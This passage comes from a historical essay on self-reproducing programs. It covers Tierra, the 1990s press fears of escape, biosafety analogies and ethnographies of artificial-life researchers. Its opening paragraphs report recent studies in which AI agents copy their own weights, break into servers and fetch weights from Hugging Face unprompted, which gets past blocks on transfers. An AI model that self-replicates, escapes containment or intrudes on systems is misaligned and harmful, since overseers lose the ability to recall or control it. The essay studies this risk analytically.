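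Training a large model from scratch for every generation would cost far too much, and when Hintze tried having a small commercial-style model teach its successor, only part of its knowledge carried over. Selection also tends to favor accurate copying, and a language model could reduce its error rate to zero, which would make it very good at reproducing but unable to evolve.

Exact copying makes recall easier in one way, because every copy has the same weights and defenders can look for one fixed, very large file. However, exact copies do not all behave alike. The 2025 Fudan study hardly ever found two identical sequences of actions, even from the same agent. A reasoning agent might also try something new when a defense stops it, without waiting for its weights to mutate. It could therefore adapt to a cleanup in a way that no 1990s virus could.

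Copying also makes agents harder to contain because, as Air and colleagues point out, stopping a spreading agent means disabling every copy. In some of their successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. Blocking large transfers from the first machine would not have stopped those agents.

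Ray had relied on an invented machine to contain his programs, which could do nothing useful outside it. AI agents are useful because they can act on real computers, so isolating them depends on closing every route out. An agent can also search for such a route, which a Tierra organism could find only by accident.

Palisade's agents broke into servers and installed unchanged weights. None of this was evolution, because the agents did not produce altered offspring that competed over generations. If copies began to pass on what they had learned, the closest parallel in Farmer and Belin's essay would be culture, which can change behavior without changing the organisms themselves.

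## How researchers, journalists and ethnographers described the danger

Nobody in the 1990s had success rates like these to report, so journalists explaining how dangerous a self-reproducing program might be relied on researchers' opinions and on comparisons with more familiar dangers. Their articles and anthropologists' studies of the researchers show how people understood the risk. They are poor evidence of how large the risk was, because a quotation from a worried scientist shows only what that scientist felt.

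### Reports from Santa Fe

According to Yaeger, few journalists attended the first artificial life workshop, but quite a number came to the second, in February 1990. The New York Times published its report, *Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* (1990), on 25 February. The report paraphrased unnamed scientists, describing how researchers might accidentally release an "inextinguishable data-eating monster" that would collapse the country's data networks. It also quoted Russell Brand, a computer scientist at a Palo Alto software company who had worked on computer security for the government. Brand said, "Once things get out they are very hard to control," and wanted people to consider the consequences of the research early.

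Brand's warning about escape was reasonable, since the internet worm had spread out of control only fifteen months before. But the article's example of evolving programs was the simulated ants from Los Angeles, which could not copy themselves and so could not escape. The newspaper did not mention Tierra, which Ray had started less than eight weeks earlier.

Time magazine covered the field in *In Search of Artificial Life* while Levy was still writing his book. According to the subheading, some scientists believed the things inside their computers were alive, and the scary part was that they might be right. The article itself was calmer, reporting that computer viruses were not really alive because they did not evolve or metabolize, and that nobody yet claimed to have created true artificial life.

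Time warned that self-reproducing machines, which might one day clean up toxic waste or explore space, could multiply uncontrollably. Farmer illustrated the danger with Stanislaw Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which space explorers find a planet with a ring like Saturn's, made of armed satellites and robots from a defense system that has kept copying itself. The example fits Farmer and Belin's essay, in which the worst case was self-reproducing weapons. But Time placed it right after the cleaning machines, which made a warning about military uses read like a warning about research in general.

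A Los Angeles Times columnist called the researchers "young Dr. Frankensteins" on 8 February, while the workshop was still going on. The columnist was happy for them to study life by imitating it, or to breed useful technology, but objected to the belief, which Moravec and Farmer had expressed, that software might succeed humanity. The column did not discuss containment. If researchers really wanted software to succeed humanity, the columnist concluded, their work was as threatening as the atomic bomb, which had also come from Los Alamos.

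Yaeger reported that Langton said in a discussion at the workshop that physicists had developed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos in secret, for a military purpose and without considering the consequences. Langton said he had deliberately organised the first artificial life workshop, at the same laboratory, to be the opposite in all three respects. This was a serious answer about motives, but it only partly addressed safety, because openness lets outsiders copy the programs as well as check the experiment.

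### Microbes, predators and rules for genetic engineering

Spafford compared virus experiments to work with smallpox, but he gave the New York Times a gentler example. He asked whether it would be ethical to release a real virus that protected people against leukemia without their knowledge or consent. The newspaper pointed out that the Sabin polio vaccine already did something similar. Vaccinated people can pass its weakened live virus to others, making them immune too. Spafford's question emphasizes consent because it applies even to a program that does only good.

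People also used the comparison with disease to think about how to respond to an outbreak. Brand said that several government agencies were competing to run a disease control center for computer viruses, and he thought people might have to report infections to the government within two or three years, though ordinary computer users never had to. Other researchers argued that variety among living things keeps one invader from wiping out a whole population, and that personal computers were vulnerable because they increasingly ran the same software. This argument is sound for worms and viruses, and Tierra's invented computer was an extreme case of it.

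The New York Times compared the scientists' fears to the worst nightmares about genetic engineering. That comparison can be reassuring, because the biologists had responded by making rules for themselves. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two conferences that the biochemist Paul Berg organized at Asilomar, California, one on laboratory hazards in January 1973 and a better-known one on recombinant DNA two years later. Berg knew that many people working with viruses were now biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions.

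Artificial life had a similar problem, because people trained in ecology or physics were writing the kind of program that worried computer security specialists. The field had no rules as formal as the biologists', only the protocol that Farmer and Belin said all responsible researchers followed. Such rules work best when the people who can do the experiments belong to one profession and depend on its approval. Ludwig worked outside any university, published his viruses in a book, and did not depend on the approval of any such profession.

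Levy compared Ray's first plan, to let programs evolve directly in a real computer, to bringing a deadly predator into an ecosystem that had evolved no defense against it. He added that natural selection would favor the organisms that were hardest to eradicate, so mutated versions might survive like insects immune to DDT. The second comparison describes a different danger, because trying to kill the insects leaves resistant survivors to breed and spread. The recall argument rests on the same process.

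The predator comparison holds only if the predator can survive in its new environment. Levy applied it to a plan that Ray had already abandoned, then explained that the simulated computer removed the danger. A reader who remembered only the comparison would have thought the danger much greater than Levy described.

### The reserve

Ray preferred to compare the project to a nature reserve. Slack (1994) introduced this comparison to Wired readers that August in *Revolution in A-Life Evolution*. Ray hoped most volunteers would support the "digital reserve" out of reverence for life. In *Virtual Evolution*, an article for the California Academy of Sciences' magazine, Slack described the digital reserve alongside the real one Ray wanted to create in Costa Rica. Ray said both gave organisms a space to evolve "with a minimum of human intervention."

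A biohazard laboratory is meant to protect the public, so killing every organism at the end of an experiment is good practice. The same act would be a catastrophe in a nature reserve, which is meant to protect the organisms. People who think of Tierra as a reserve will worry about intruders, as participants in the 1995 workshop did when they compared a hijacker to someone who clears a rain forest for bananas, but they may worry less about harm to people outside it. Slack's Wired article mixed the two ideas, since the reserve it described needed a barrier so that the creatures "can't escape and devour the computers they occupy".

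The comparison also made the organisms sound more vulnerable than they were. Unlike a species that dies out in Costa Rica, successful organisms could be run again by anyone, because Tierra's genebank saved them to disk. Ray's team did not treat the organisms as precious, either. They regularly killed everything on a machine to force the rest to migrate, and took Tierra off the internet when someone complained about the traffic. The idea of a reserve probably did more to recruit volunteers than to guide decisions when the organisms caused trouble.

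### Frankenstein and *Jurassic Park*

Howard Rheingold, introducing an excerpt from Levy's book in the magazine Whole Earth Review, wondered whether "Mary Shelley and a thousand horror movies were right" and some forces were best left alone. He wanted people to decide, before they lost control of the process, whether to create their possible successors. *Frankenstein* was a popular reference among the researchers too. According to Yaeger, Farmer listed it at the 1990 workshop among the early literature on artificial life. The 1993 catalogue of Ars Electronica, an Austrian art festival, called Yaeger a modern successor to Dr. Frankenstein, which it meant as a compliment, and reported that his business card said "Micro Cosmic God".

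In articles like these, Frankenstein's name stands for the arrogance of creating life. In Shelley's novel, Frankenstein abandons his creature, which turns violent after people reject it. Later he starts to build it a mate but destroys her, partly because he fears that the pair would have children and overrun the world. The journalists did not mention his decision to destroy the mate, which is the part of the story relevant to self-reproducing programs. Farmer came closer to the abandonment of the creature when he told the Los Angeles Times that humanity's successors might be "cold and malevolent" if people failed in their task as creators.

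Steven Spielberg's 1993 film *Jurassic Park* is more directly about containment. In the Science History Institute's *Science Interrupted*, the zoologist Matthew Cobb argues that the film is really about the dangers of genetic engineering, not rampaging dinosaurs. The park's scientists make all their dinosaurs female to stop them breeding, but some change sex and breed anyway. The scientists also make the animals depend on a dietary supplement, much like the artificial "vitamin" that the Foresight Institute later suggested for replicators.

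The participants in Ray's workshop had this film and *Terminator 2* in mind when they dismissed the fear of escape. They were right that Tierra's organisms had nowhere else to live. But the film's dinosaurs breed because their designers failed to foresee what the animals could do, and Tierra's programmers made a milder mistake of that kind when mutated organisms crashed their simulator a year later. The film is not evidence that such mistakes are common, because its plot depends on the fences failing.

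### Nervous listeners

By 1995 Ray had explained to many audiences why Tierra's organisms couldn't escape. He told Dibbell, who was writing for Wired, that the explanation "quiets the nervous people, but some of them continue to look nervous."

Ray did not say how many in the audience stayed nervous or why, and their nervousness does not necessarily mean they misunderstood his explanation. Some may not have followed the argument about invented instruction sets. Others may have followed it but reasonably doubted that the simulator was free of bugs. Or they may have worried about something the argument did not cover, as Shimomura did when he reviewed the project and concentrated on what people might do with it.

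Dibbell also asked Langton about computer viruses, and Langton replied, "We're just going to have to live with them." He expected the world's computer networks to become complex enough to support a great variety of programs that evolved on their own. He was right that viruses would persist, but his prediction about evolution was much more speculative, because the viruses in circulation changed only when people rewrote or disguised them.

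Dibbell used the prediction to argue for Ray's project. He wrote that a wild ecology of programs might appear anyway, so it would be better to cultivate one deliberately, because this was a niche "that will be filled, whether we fill it deliberately or not." The argument fails because Tierra's organisms could not live in an ordinary computer. This made Tierra safe, but it also meant that its organisms could not take the place of the viruses that did live there. At most, people might have learned something from them about how to deal with evolving programs.

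### Why researchers called programs alive

Langton insisted that the word "artificial" applied only to the materials. He told Kelly that researchers were observing "real life in an artificial medium". But in the discussion where Langton talked about the bomb, the computer scientist Alan Kay said that the field was still more like a puppet show, and that nobody needed to worry about legal rights for the programs yet.

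N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, asked why anyone would make such a claim. For *Narratives of Artificial Life*, a chapter of her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman*, she read Ray's published and unpublished papers, attended his lectures and talked with him at the Santa Fe Institute, the research center most closely associated with the field. She also analyzed a promotional video the institute made in 1992, which showed Tierra's organisms as antlike creatures in a landscape lit by lightning, with a death's head as the reaper. The program itself displayed bar charts, and researchers had to study the code to work out that one organism was a parasite on another. Hayles concluded that the programs seemed alive largely because of the stories people told about them.

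She found two reasons for the claim. The first was philosophical, since many researchers believed that life is a matter of how something is organized and that what it is made of is secondary. If so, a program with the right organization is alive. The second was the field's standing among scientists. Critics can always object that a simulation's results come from how someone programmed it and reveal nothing about nature. If the program is itself alive, researchers can study it for its own sake. Langton compared this to chemistry, where researchers learned much more once they could make new compounds as well as study natural ones.

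The second reason is weaker than it looks, because even if Tierra's organisms were alive, their parasites might still be a product of Ray's design choices. Biologists would still have to check whether anything similar held for plants and animals. Using her method, Hayles could show how the claim helped the field, but not that researchers made it for that purpose. She is also less reliable on containment. She attributed it to Tierra's template matching, but any invented instruction set would have confined the programs, as Core War's did without templates.

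The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich lived among the researchers during his fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute and interviewed Langton, Ray and others. The fieldwork led to a Stanford dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), and a book, *Silicon Second Nature* (1998). By Hayles's account, many of the people he interviewed described a simulated world as complete and closed, with everything in it arising from its own simple laws. People who think of a simulation this way may find it hard to take escape seriously, although neither Helmreich nor Hayles is reported to have drawn that conclusion.

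Helmreich argued that the researchers built their own culture's ideas about family, sex, race and economics into their artificial worlds. He also described the field as something like a religion for some of its members. Levy had independently made the same comparison, telling Time "It's almost a religion" and saying that the researchers felt they were entering "taboo territory." Masoud Yazdani reviewed Helmreich's book for Times Higher Education in *Scientists who need to get ALife* (1999) and found it rewarding but an uneasy mixture of popular science and anthropology thesis.

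In 1994 the institute had issued an earlier version as a working paper, in which Helmreich compared the belief that programs were alive to the beliefs of the Trobriand Islanders. Hayles reports that administrators took the paper off the shelves and removed it from their list of publications, objecting that it was unscientific and misrepresented the institute's research. This secondhand account, from a scholar who sympathized with Helmreich, is the closest thing to an official reply.

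Fieldwork elsewhere gave a different impression. For *Artificial Life: A Technoscience Leaving Modernity?* (1997), the Norwegian anthropologist Lars Risan spent eight months of 1994 with the researchers at the University of Sussex who were evolving robot controllers. They often used words for living things ironically, making air quotes around a robot's "brain" or jokingly calling simulated animals "these guys". Inman Harvey, one of the people Risan studied, wrote the foreword and called the report "extremely fair and insightful".

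The Santa Fe and Sussex studies are compatible. Helmreich worked at the center that promoted the field, while Risan worked with a small group, many of whom distrusted grand claims about machine intelligence. Given this difference, the boldest statements from Santa Fe may not represent the opinion of the whole field.

Risan also met a doctoral student who thought people should give up some control over their technology. The student recalled a failure of California's telephone network that engineers had traced, after a night's work, to one faulty line in about a billion. He argued that systems that size were reaching the limit of what people could understand, so it might be better to let them evolve. The phone company would then no longer know exactly how its software worked, but the software would still be on the company's own machines, so this was a different loss of control from the one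 that worried Brand. Journalists and researchers who wrote about programs "out of control" did not always make clear which kind of loss they meant.

### Alarm and money

Calling programs alive alarmed some people. Time's subheading presented the possibility itself as the scary part, and the Los Angeles Times columnist was reacting to talk of successors. But the more practical warnings did not depend on programs being alive. Brand and Spafford were thinking of programs that had already spread out of control, and the internet worm had jammed thousands of computers.

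The claim added a separate fear, that people might lose their special place in the world. Risan saw this in a campus bar, where a visiting sociologist argued with three researchers about a planned humanlike robot. When one of them asked whether he had moral reasons for not wanting the robot to be intelligent, the sociologist admitted that he did. He feared that if machines became like people, people would become like machines. Explaining instruction sets could not have answered that fear, which may partly explain why some of Ray's listeners still looked nervous.

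The evidence that the word brought in money is much weaker. Hayles made a good case that it helped the field compete for attention, but she gave no figures for grants. Ray had his idea before he had support for it. His colleagues at Delaware "virtually laughed" him out of a seminar when he proposed the experiment, Levy reported, and they had already voted against giving him tenure. He did the early work while neglecting a tropical ecology project for which he had a grant. According to Slack, Tierra won him tenure, and his Japanese laboratory paid for the network version partly because some of the organisms might become products it could sell.

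A researcher at Sussex, whom Risan calls John, thought that much of the work there was really a kind of art. He said that the group could never admit this to the agencies that funded it and would have to call the work engineering, which he thought would please them. He liked to provoke his colleagues, and he was exaggerating, but he did not suggest telling the agencies that anything was alive.
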